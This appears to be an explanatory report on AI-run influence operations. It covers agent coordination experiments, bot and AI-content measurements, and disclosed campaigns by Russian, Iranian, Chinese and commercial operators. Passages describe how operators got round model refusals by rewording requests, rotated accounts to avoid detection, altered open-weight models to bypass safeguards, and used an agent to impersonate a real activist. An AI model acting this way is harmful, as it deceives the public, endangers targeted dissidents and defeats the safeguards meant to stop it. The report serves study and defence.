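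A leading commercial model would cost an operator far more. In August, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, so generating 20 million tokens a day would cost $1,000, not counting input tokens. Anthropic could also close the operator's account if it noticed the campaign, whereas nobody can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Good information remains scarce. A model without current local news can write 200,000 different complaints about a bypass plan that the council dropped last night. Many causes also had more arguments than anyone would read before AI, as Alexander argued about vaccine scepticism.

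### Coordination

Bot network operators used to have to write scripts and timetables for every account. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this work AI agents could do themselves.

Researchers built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the same open-weight model. Ten of the agents were operators, assigned to run a campaign that promoted a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics and half leaned against them.

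The researchers tried three arrangements, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, which a separate agent turned into a ranked list of five.

Knowing who their teammates were increased the operators' coordination more than holding discussions did. When the operators knew only the goal, 82% of the posts they re-shared came from one another. This rose to 96% when they also knew their teammates, and was 94% when they held discussions as well. Ordinary agents also re-shared the operators' posts more, an average of 0.75 times per post when the operators knew only the goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates, and 1.19 times when they also held discussions. But ordinary agents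 did not comment more, and the operators' audience did not become more diverse.

Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate without human guidance, but the evidence is a little weaker than it sounds. Although they write in the main text that the agents received no explicit guidelines on coordination, in the appendix they describe the prompt for the second arrangement as containing "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the teamwork may therefore have come from following instructions. They also ran each arrangement only three times, so small differences between the second and third could easily be due to chance.

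The operators were easy to tell apart from everyone else. Pairs of their posts scored about 0.9 on a measure of similarity in meaning (the maximum is 1), compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents. The posts they re-shared also overlapped about three times as much. The swarm in the *Science* scenario would have to coordinate without leaving such an obvious pattern, and this experiment did not show agents doing this.

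Someone also has to choose the goal, pay the bills and find people who know the target country. The networks in Meta's report still relied on freelancers and outside contractors for some of this. Meta had not yet seen hostile groups use AI agents on a large scale, though it expects defenders' advantage to shrink as agents improve.

### Distribution to real readers

In 2022, €10 could buy either 200 comments or about 90,000 fake views. Such comments and views help a bot network only if ranking software counts them as real interest.

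AI can make this kind of fake engagement more convincing. Meta removed a network whose accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. It was run from Israel, apparently for several paying clients. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI service to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts. About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, although it had spent only about $100 on adverts. Meta does not report how many of those followers were real people or how much the comments helped.

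Other networks had very different results:

| Network in Meta's report | Accounts and Pages removed | Followers on Facebook | Followers on Instagram | Spending on adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From France and Spain, aimed at France and French-speaking Africa | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| From Israel, aimed at eight countries | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| From Russia, aimed at Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | none reported | $1,400 |
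| From Russia, aimed mainly at France (the Burke Institute) | 24 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |

Neither a large number of accounts nor sophisticated personas guaranteed an audience. The Burke Institute had some of the most elaborate AI personas in the report, but ended up with about 400 followers, or one for every $16 it spent on adverts. The network from France and Spain had fewer than 40 accounts and Pages but nearly 190,000 followers. It first ran patriotic adverts without obvious political content, and showed its politics only after people had started following it. Followers are only a rough measure of reach.

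Russia's Doppelganger campaign is a more extreme case. It has tried to place simple political adverts in huge numbers, mainly in France and Germany, without building personas or followers. Meta says its systems usually block the adverts before anyone sees them. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, making the adverts cheaper would help the campaign little.

Emotional content sometimes spreads without followers or adverts. A network of about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, posed as charities and animal rescuers and reached potential donors with distressing videos. Other operators can use AI to make more shocking or touching material, but the time people spend on it won't grow as fast. If the number of posts doubles and people read no more than before, the average post gets half as many readers.

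### Feedback on what works

A campaign can count likes at almost no cost, but finding out whether it has changed anyone's mind is much harder. Campaigns have traditionally used surveys or had staff read the replies. Meta's report describes one network that ran opinion polls alongside its fake accounts. Meta attributes the network to ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, and a Russian PR firm. In the United States, the network promoted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, while asking Americans whether they viewed him positively.

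The network also used polls as propaganda, asking emotionally charged, leading questions and then advertising the answers as if they were reliable statistics. An operator learns little about public opinion from such polls, because the questions push people towards the desired answer.

An LLM can read every reply to a campaign, sort the objections and write new versions of a message, but comparing those versions requires many human readers. Suppose 2% of people share one version of a post and 2.2% share another. By the usual statistical standards, an operator would need about 80,000 readers for each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Burke Institute had too few followers to run such a test. The swarm described in *Science*, which would run millions of small experiments, would need either a vast audience or messages that differed greatly in effect. Reactions from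 other bots would make the results less reliable.

Simulated readers would be a cheap substitute for real ones if they reacted as people do. *IO Factory* uses a simulated audience to study influence campaigns. In its feedback loop, a "manager" program reviews how opinion is moving and sends private guidance to AI operators, which post on an imitation social network.

The main experiments used 13 matched pairs of runs for each of two campaigns. Both runs in a pair had the same 10,000 simulated civilians, but only one had the manager and 1,000 operators. The operators raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and support for eating insects by 0.132, compared with the runs without them. A separate campaign against trust in public institutions shifted opinion by 0.336. The researchers also ran the system with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators to test whether it could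 work on a larger scale.

These numbers depend on how the simulation changes a civilian's mind. Each time a civilian's encounter with a post enters the measurements, a second use of the LLM judges the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and how confident it is in that judgement. If the post qualifies, a fixed rule calculates the effect:

change = persuasiveness × trust in source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

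With invented values of 0.5 for persuasiveness, 0.4 for trust, 0.1 for the update rate, 0.8 for confidence and 1 for everything else, one post moves a civilian by 0.016 points. The researchers set the update rate themselves, and doubling it would double this change even if the post were no better. The rule also has no term for irritation or backlash, so at worst a post that argues for the operators' goal leaves a civilian's view unchanged. The 0.336 therefore can't be used to estimate how many real people such a campaign would persuade, and the researchers warn against reading it that way.

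A simulated audience is better suited to comparing campaigns under the same assumptions. About 90% of the measured encounters in the campaign against public institutions changed a civilian's score, compared with 34% for the message about Russia and 29% for the one about insects. Researchers can trace each change to a particular post, which they can rarely do on a real platform. They also know which accounts are fake, so they could use the records to test detection methods.

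Both simulations, however, gave their operators things that are scarce in reality. The operators did not have to buy accounts, and no platform removed them. In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, the network had only 50 agents, and each agent's feed offered up to 100 posts a round, half of them picked at random from accounts it didn't follow, so any operator would have found it hard to go unnoticed. In the main runs of *IO Factory*, one account in eleven worked for the campaign, and about half of the civilians interacted with an operator. A real campaign might match that share of accounts in a small online community such as Mali's, but could hardly do so on a global platform.

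## How much online activity is automated today?

The share of online activity that comes from bots depends on what is measured, although headlines regularly announce that bots have overtaken people. A figure may be the share of web traffic that comes from software, the share of accounts that software runs, the share of pages and posts that AI wrote, or the share of people's attention that this material gets. The latest figures range from more than half, for some kinds of traffic, to between 1% and 3%, for listening on one music service.

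### Traffic

Bots' share of web traffic rose from 51% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, according to the *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) by Imperva, a security company owned by Thales. Imperva regards most of these bots as malicious. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* puts the malicious share at 40% of all traffic, which leaves about 13% for search crawlers and other bots that websites generally welcome. Imperva's examples of harmful automation include taking over customers' accounts, repeatedly checking prices and exploiting promotional offers, all of which can cost shops a lot of money but don't involve publishing content.

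In data from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, bots made 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Cloudflare's figure for requests for web pages themselves was much higher, at 57.4% in the week ending 5 June, according to PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds*.

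Much of this gap probably comes from the way browsers work. When a person opens a news article, the browser requests the page and then perhaps thirty images, fonts and scripts. A crawler may request only the page. If one person and one crawler visit, the crawler makes half of the page requests but only one of the 32 total requests, or 3%. We can't infer much about the rest of the internet from either figure. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* points out that the page figure leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, games and email.

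Cloudflare's figures suggest that bots had already overtaken people in 2025, although PPC Land dates the change to June 2026. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that people made only 43.5% of page requests in 2025. The bots' share that year was within about a percentage point of the share that made news in June 2026.

Most of this activity has nothing to do with persuasion. Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, including search engines. Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search index and for AI training, made 4.5% of all page requests in 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025), and other AI bots made 4.2%. AI assistants that fetch pages for users are still a small part of the total, but their crawling grew more than fifteenfold during the year.

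These assistants can raise the bots' share even when a person is behind every visit. Someone who used to open five pages to choose a kettle may now ask a chatbot, which opens twenty and writes a summary, so twenty bot visits replace five human ones. Crawlers that gather training data are much more common. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, they made up 68% of AI-driven traffic in data that the security firm Human Security collected in 2025, while AI agents accounted for a tiny percentage. Training crawlers don't persuade anyone directly, but they are how planted text reaches a model.

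The companies that publish these numbers also sell protection against bots. Imperva warns in its report summary that businesses which assume their users are human "risk misreading their own systems", and offers them defence recommendations. Thales' *2026 Bad Bot Report* (2026) draws on the work of teams that investigate and fight bot attacks. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but each firm sees only the traffic that passes through its own systems, and websites that pay for protection may attract more bots than other websites.

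### Accounts

Meta is in the best position to count fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram, but the summary in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports removals and gives no estimate of the share of accounts that are fake. In 2025 the company removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. This number is hard to interpret because it would rise if there were more fake accounts or if Meta got better at finding them. Scam centres also employ people, so many of these accounts may not have been bots.

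Outsiders have tried to estimate the share of users on X, formerly Twitter, that are bots. In the best-known attempt, Onur Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 that between 9% and 15% of Twitter users were bots, as *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) recounts. Such estimates usually depend on a classifier, a program that learns from accounts already labelled as bots or people and then scores other accounts. Researchers choose a cut-off score and count the accounts above it as bots.

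An estimate of how many accounts are bots can depend as much on the classifier's cut-off as on the accounts themselves. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) applied a classifier to a public sample of 100 Twitter accounts. The classifier counted 16% of them as bots with a cut-off of 0.5 and 6% with a cut-off of 0.7. Nobody had labelled the accounts as bots or humans, so there was no way to tell which figure was closer to the truth.

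A more basic criticism is that classifiers mislabel people as bots. The highest-scoring accounts in that sample had names such as Richard37226643, almost no followers, almost no posts and empty profiles. The paper describes these results as plausible. But a person who signed up, accepted the username that Twitter suggested and never came back would have an account that looked the same. The lowest scorers included the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, who had 15.3 million followers. A classifier that mostly separated busy accounts from neglected ones would also give O'Neal a low score and the empty accounts high ones.

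Botometer, formerly Menczer's BotOrNot, lets users record their own verdict after they look up an account. Of the 5,710 responses in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026), 3,528 (62%) called the account human, 1,285 called it a bot and 897 called it a "cyborg", a mixture of the two. It is striking that most responses were "human", since people presumably look up accounts they already doubt. The responses don't measure Botometer's accuracy, though, because users can be wrong and those who leave feedback may be unusual.

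Better training data would help, but other classifiers supply some of the labels. TwiBot-22, a dataset of a million Twitter users, got its labels from eight hand-written rules and seven existing classifiers, and another program then refined the labels. A new detector that agrees with them may have learned the older classifiers' mistakes.

The argument has more or less stalled for lack of data. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, the company began charging high prices for access to its data and threatened to sue researchers who didn't delete what they had already collected. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), this leaves researchers with old datasets that they can't use to reliably check how well a detector works today. Botometer came back in September 2024, but it provides only past scores. As a result, there is no good independent estimate of the current share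 of bots on X, and Altman's impression that LLMs now run many of its accounts is difficult to confirm or refute.

Counting accounts does not measure how much they post. In September 2022, the analytics firm Similarweb attributed roughly 20% to 30% of US content on Twitter to bots, according to *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026). This was two months before ChatGPT's release, so bots could already produce a lot of content without LLMs.

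### Content

Studies of online content test whether AI wrote it, not whether a bot posted it. If a resident uses ChatGPT to tidy up a complaint about the bypass, that adds to the AI-written share, but a bot copying a human's complaint word for word does not. These studies can therefore show that AI is writing more online content, but not that bot networks are publishing it.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of web pages, estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

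These estimates depend on programs that detect AI-written text, which make many mistakes on ordinary web pages. Visokay and colleagues tested their main detector, Open Pangram, on pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It also missed 28% of the fully AI-written English text in one benchmark and 64% of the AI-written text in other languages. The researchers used a second detector for English pages and corrected their estimates for both kinds of error. Their most reliable estimate is the 33% share for English. Their 17% estimate for pages with no English depends on much larger corrections, and the test material came from 2023 models.

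The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector but found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The researchers did not correct for detection errors, but this can't explain most of the difference. If the detector missed three in ten AI-written pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the true share would be about 13%, still far below 33%.

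The two teams probably used different thresholds for flagging a page as AI-written. Pew's version flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so its threshold seems to have been stricter than in the version that flagged 4.5%. The teams also prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard material and left out pages with very little text, whereas Pew gave the detector all the text in the body of the page. Any single percentage for "the AI-written web" depends partly on choices like these.

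AI-generated text is more common in new material than on the web as a whole, much of which is older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center's figure rises from 10% to 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that they are not a random sample. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also arrived at roughly 35% for English-language websites published by mid-2025, using samples from the Internet Archive and testing the longest paragraph on each page. They think the growth comes largely from economic incentives, not from any coordinated plan.

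The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* examined 55,400 English-language articles and concluded that AI had mainly written half of those published in early 2026. Its three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written. On average, they missed no more than 2% of new test articles taken straight from a chatbot. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had edited, which may be harder to classify.

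Graphite also found that AI's share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025, when Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up. A flat share of new articles is compatible with a rising share of all pages. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gained 100 pages a year, half of them written by AI, AI would have written 50 of 1,100 pages (4.5%) after one year and 100 of 1,200 (8.3%) after two. But a flat share of new pages would not make this growth accelerate, so AI's share of other kinds of new page may be catching up with its share of new articles. Almost four-fifths of the increase that Visokay and colleagues measured came from sites that few important sites link to. Their examples include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon, whose pages would rarely qualify as articles.

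Social media posts are harder to study because detectors need more text than most posts contain. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) examined 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. Their detector classified 23% of them as "AI-generated", its highest category. It also classified 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT that way, presumably by mistake. If it still wrongly flags 6.6% of human-written posts, the true share of AI-generated posts would be about 18% if it misses none of them, or about 24% if it misses a quarter.

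LinkedIn seems to be an extreme case. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reports an earlier study's estimate that AI generated around 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. That period began almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so the share was probably higher by the end.

### Attention

Music streaming shows unusually clearly how much AI material people upload compared with how much others listen to. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its October press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days, these tracks make up more than half of all uploads. Yet they account for only 1% to 3% of streams.

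Most of those streams may not involve a listener at all. In a common kind of fraud, somebody uploads tracks and uses software to play them repeatedly in order to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. Out of every 1,000 streams, then, between 10 and 30 go to AI tracks. If 85% of them are fraudulent, only between 1.5 and 4.5 are genuine:

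1,000 × 1% × 15% = 1.5

1,000 × 3% × 15% = 4.5

By this calculation, tracks that make up half of the uploads on a busy day receive less than half a percent of all streams from real listeners. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the 85% is Deezer's upper figure and comes from the previous year.

Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for their small share of streams. That small share therefore doesn't show that listeners have rejected AI music, and it might be very different on a service that recommended the same tracks. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people could not tell two AI songs from a real one in a blind test. The comparison is also between one day's uploads and streams from the whole catalogue, which includes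 decades of famous songs. Most new human-made tracks probably get very few streams as well.

Detector errors seem to be a smaller problem. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones, much lower error rates than those of the text detectors. But these are the company's own figures, and it licenses the detector to others.

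AI music can reach many people even if it makes up a small share of listening. According to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none. A single track is presumably enough to count someone in the 57%, so the figure is little guide to how long people listen to AI music.

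Search engines seem to filter AI material too. In a companion study by Graphite, AI wrote 14% of the pages that ranked highest on Google and 18% of those that appeared in assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, according to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*. Both figures are far below AI's share of new articles, though some of the top pages may be older than ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues also found AI text on 12% of pages in the group of sites best connected by links, compared with 28% in the least connected group. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of the time in the best-connected group, which holds only about 4% of the pages.

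The best evidence for social media comes from a browser extension by Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors, which checks posts as users scroll past them. Pangram analyzed 1,002,627 posts from users who had agreed to share their data, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. The table gives the share of posts that Pangram judged fully AI-generated between April and June 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

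| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts of more than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Pangram flagged 13.8% of posts across all the platforms, according to its report, which is quoted in the blog post *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. LinkedIn accounted for about a third of the posts but 62% of those flagged. Without LinkedIn, the share would fall to about 8%.

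Pangram's figures come closer to measuring attention than a count of everything published, but people who install an AI detector are not typical users. The company also counted each post once, however many users saw it. It excluded posts of fewer than 50 words, which leaves out much ordinary conversation, especially on X. Pangram, like the traffic companies, also has a product to sell. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* nevertheless covered the results because its reporter had seen no other data on how popular AI-generated content was.

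LinkedIn shows no sign of the wide gap between output and attention that Deezer reports. AI's share of the posts that Pangram's users saw was, if anything, higher than the share Wu and colleagues found among posts in general, although the periods and detectors differed. When Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author, each 0.1 increase in a post's AI score (on a scale from 0 to 1) went with 1.5% more reactions and comments. The AI-assisted posts tended to be longer and contain fewer links, which accounted for most of the association. Authors who care most about popularity may also be the ones who use AI, so the study doesn't show that AI caused the extra engagement. It does suggest that neither LinkedIn's users nor its feed penalise AI writing much.

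Whether large amounts of AI material reach people therefore seems to depend heavily on how the platform handles it. Even if bots posted every AI-written item, none of the available figures would show them taking more than half of people's attention on any service. The figures also don't measure perceived opinion or irreversibility, and the quiet bots in the second town forum would not stand out in any of them.

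| Quantity | Latest good figure | What it measures | Test of a takeover it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Imperva: 53% of web traffic in 2025. TechnologyChecker, from Cloudflare data: 35.5% of requests in the third quarter of 2026 | Visits by any software, including search crawlers and AI assistants | Output, but only in the loosest sense |
| Accounts | No reliable current share for Facebook or X; 9–15% of Twitter users in 2017 | Accounts that a classifier judged to be automated | Output, indirectly, since accounts differ in how much they post |
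| Web pages | Visokay and colleagues: about 24% in August 2026 | Pages with text that AI wrote or edited, whoever published them | Output, as an imperfect guide to what bots publish |
| New articles | Graphite: about 50% in early 2026 | English-language articles that AI mainly wrote | Output, with the same weakness |
| Social media posts on users' screens | Pangram: 13.8% between April and June 2026 | Fully AI-generated posts of at least 50 words that users of its extension scrolled past | Attention, roughly |
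| Music streams | Wendel: 1–3% in October 2026, many of them probably fraudulent | Plays of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer | Attention, on a service that does not recommend such tracks |

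## What have AI-run influence operations done so far?

A platform's overall share of AI-written posts can't reveal one small, well-disguised network, so most evidence about such networks comes from investigators who caught them. In the published cases, operators first used AI to write posts, later to decide which accounts should react to what, and by 2026 to open accounts and run them with little supervision. Audiences have not grown to match, and some of the most successful operations relied on a radio station or on real news outlets that published the work of invented journalists.

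### From fox8 to GoLaxy

In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer, the bot researcher at Indiana University, described 1,140 Twitter accounts that seemed to be using ChatGPT to write their posts. They called the network fox8, after one of the websites it promoted. Many of the posts were about cryptocurrency, and the accounts replied to and reposted one another. The average account had fewer than a hundred followers.

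The operator had not checked the text, so when ChatGPT declined a request, some accounts published the refusal, including the phrase "as an AI language model". The researchers searched Twitter for that phrase and worked outwards from the accounts that had used it. Neither Botometer nor the AI-text detectors of the time could reliably distinguish the accounts from real people's. If the operator had filtered out the refusals, the researchers might well have missed the network.

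In the next well-known case, the US Justice Department announced action in July 2024 against 968 accounts on X that it linked to the Russian government. Many of them posed as Americans. According to the department, a senior editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT had organised the development of the software behind the accounts, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the organisation that used it. The software, Meliorator, invented personas with biographies and political views and could make them post, like and repost. Operators had registered the accounts with email addresses at two internet domains they controlled, which helped investigators link the accounts to each other. The department seized the domains and X suspended the accounts. US agencies explained in detail how the system worked but said much less about whether anyone had paid attention to its posts.

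Anthropic's first threat report, published in 2025, showed that AI had begun to direct accounts as well as write for them. A commercial operator had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for paying clients. When a persona came across a post, Claude decided whether to like, share, comment on or ignore it. Anthropic could see these decisions because the operator used its model to make them. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

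That August, documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University described a more ambitious system. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, seemed to be using AI to study people's social media profiles and build personas for Taiwan and Hong Kong. The researchers wrote that its content "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection". GoLaxy's tools included an open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted its system to do than of what it achieved.

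### AI as writer and editor

By August 2026, Meta could identify generative AI in every influence network it described. A year earlier, mainly the best-resourced operators had used it to produce content, so using AI is now a weak indicator of an operator's sophistication. One network, which Meta linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, used LLMs to write articles for fake local news sites that supported Ukraine's military. Meta removed 88 accounts, and the ones on Instagram had about 500 followers in total.

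Some operators have used AI to influence debates about AI. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One probably belonged to a private firm working for provincial governments. Two months later, X removed about 200,000 Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted against data centres.

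The Burke Institute, the fake think tank with lifelike AI personas and about 400 followers, published little original work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and its operators uploaded fake papers by invented authors to real academic hosting sites. Meta found the network on its own platforms after OpenAI shared what it knew.

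Other invented experts had more success. In October, OpenAI rated one Russian and one Iranian campaign at 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, the first it had reported as high-impact. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT and fake journalists to plant propaganda in media outlets around the world. An article placed this way reaches the outlet's existing readers and benefits from its reputation, while a new bot account has to build both.

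The most detailed collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers nine influence operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic rates their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, content stays within a single community on a single platform. In higher categories, it has spread to more platforms and reached more of the public. The table is ordered roughly from operations in which Claude mostly wrote or edited text to those in which it ran more of the campaign.

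| Audience | Operator | Accounts or outlets | What Claude did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Unidentified local marketer | Fake accounts on one platform | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | One |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and elsewhere | Four users supplying Russian state media | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Wrote and edited articles and broadcast captions | Not rated |
| Central African Republic | Russian-speaking media coordinator | A radio station and Telegram channels | Wrote scripts and helped manage staff | Four |
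| Iran and other countries | Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Drafted plans, manuals and personas | Three |
| United Nations, European politicians and others | User linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 influencer accounts | Wrote testimony and files on critics | Three |
| Six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 news sites and more than 320 X accounts | Rewrote news for different political audiences | Two |
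| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 X accounts | Built software to target voters and run the accounts | Two |
| Rural Bangladesh | One person | Video channels on three platforms | Invented news in fixed batches | Three |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to the MEK, an exiled opposition group | Instagram accounts and a cloned Telegram account | Impersonated an activist in live conversations | Two |

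The operation with the highest rating broadcast daily on a radio station in Bangui, Central African Republic, that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up in 2017. The coordinator used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material and to run the newsroom. Claude drafted contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and wrote criteria for judging employees' articles. The operators scored the articles against these criteria and then asked Claude which employees to keep. The Russian state media users also already had an audience. One text that Claude wrote appeared in a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and other material went out on air.

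Claude sometimes refused to help, but this had limited effect. The Bangui coordinator wanted the security forces to act against real people and asked Claude to name them as militants. Claude refused, so the coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The company behind the Malaysian operation got around some refusals by proposing blander wording for the same work.

### Automated production lines

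An operation becomes more automated when software passes each piece of work to the next stage without waiting for a person. For example, in a commercial network that Meta traced to Israel, automated accounts posted AI-written comments under posts by the network's main accounts. The network had 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Pages. Its operators called the method "Mother-Child", with the main accounts as the mothers and the commenters as the children.

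The network's politics varied by country, which supports Meta's view that it worked for several clients. It attacked candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections and opposed the governments of Iran and Angola. A small cluster commented on New York's mayoral race and posted in local Facebook groups. Meta found the network while investigating suspected coordinated accounts in the region. It had about 248,000 Instagram followers, the most of any influence network in the August report.

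LKM Company's network used automation to produce articles instead of comments. Its software prompted Claude for text in a fixed format that it could publish directly. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists, and its X accounts shared them. It sometimes rewrote the same real story with opposite political slants for different readers. Anthropic saw little sign that real people had responded, and closed the operation early.

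The Malaysian platform was built for closer targeting. It combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and gave its fake accounts a "warm-up" period of ordinary activity before using them. The operator could also set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views in support of the prime minister. The platform's dashboard showed millions of views for a senior official's account, but those figures came from the operator's own software and, even if accurate, would not show how many people had watched.

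An operation in Bangladesh was automated enough for one person to run. A program called "fake_news_3.py" prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Other software turned the results into videos, and a script could schedule them on YouTube a month ahead. The operator aimed the videos at rural supporters of the Awami League, which was then out of power, and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached a wider audience. The system could keep producing videos without much supervision, but as far as anyone knows it did not adjust them based on how viewers responded.

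The MEK operation used AI more selectively. Several people shared an AI agent that kept files of approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep working without someone directing each session. The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and then talked to his contacts from a clone of his account. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know the account was AI-assisted. The operation also scraped more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, recording details such as arrest history. It resembles the false-friends scenario more closely than any of the larger networks do. Follower counts can understate the harm from such an operation, because a conversation with a handful of Iranian dissidents could put them in danger without reaching anybody else.

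### Campaigns run by agents

On 18 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported four campaigns in which AI agents did nearly all the routine work. Investigators traced two to state-backed groups in Iran and China, and the other two to private companies in Israel. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), operators deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok.

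The agents ran on Chinese open-weight models, which developers had altered so that the agents could get around safeguards against fake accounts and manipulation. The agents opened accounts, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages and interactions. US officials told the newspaper that these were among the first known cases of agents built on Chinese models handling every stage of a campaign, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*. In the 2025 case Anthropic disclosed, by contrast, AI decided how existing personas should respond to posts.

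The Iranian campaign targeted the United States with accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in big cities. They shared popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and promoted criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them during the first half of the year.

This closely matches a network in Meta's August report. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run by Iranians posing as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. The operators managed meme accounts, tagged journalists and politicians hoping to work with them, and posted anti-Republican material. About 79,400 accounts followed the network on Instagram. Meta found it through an internal investigation.

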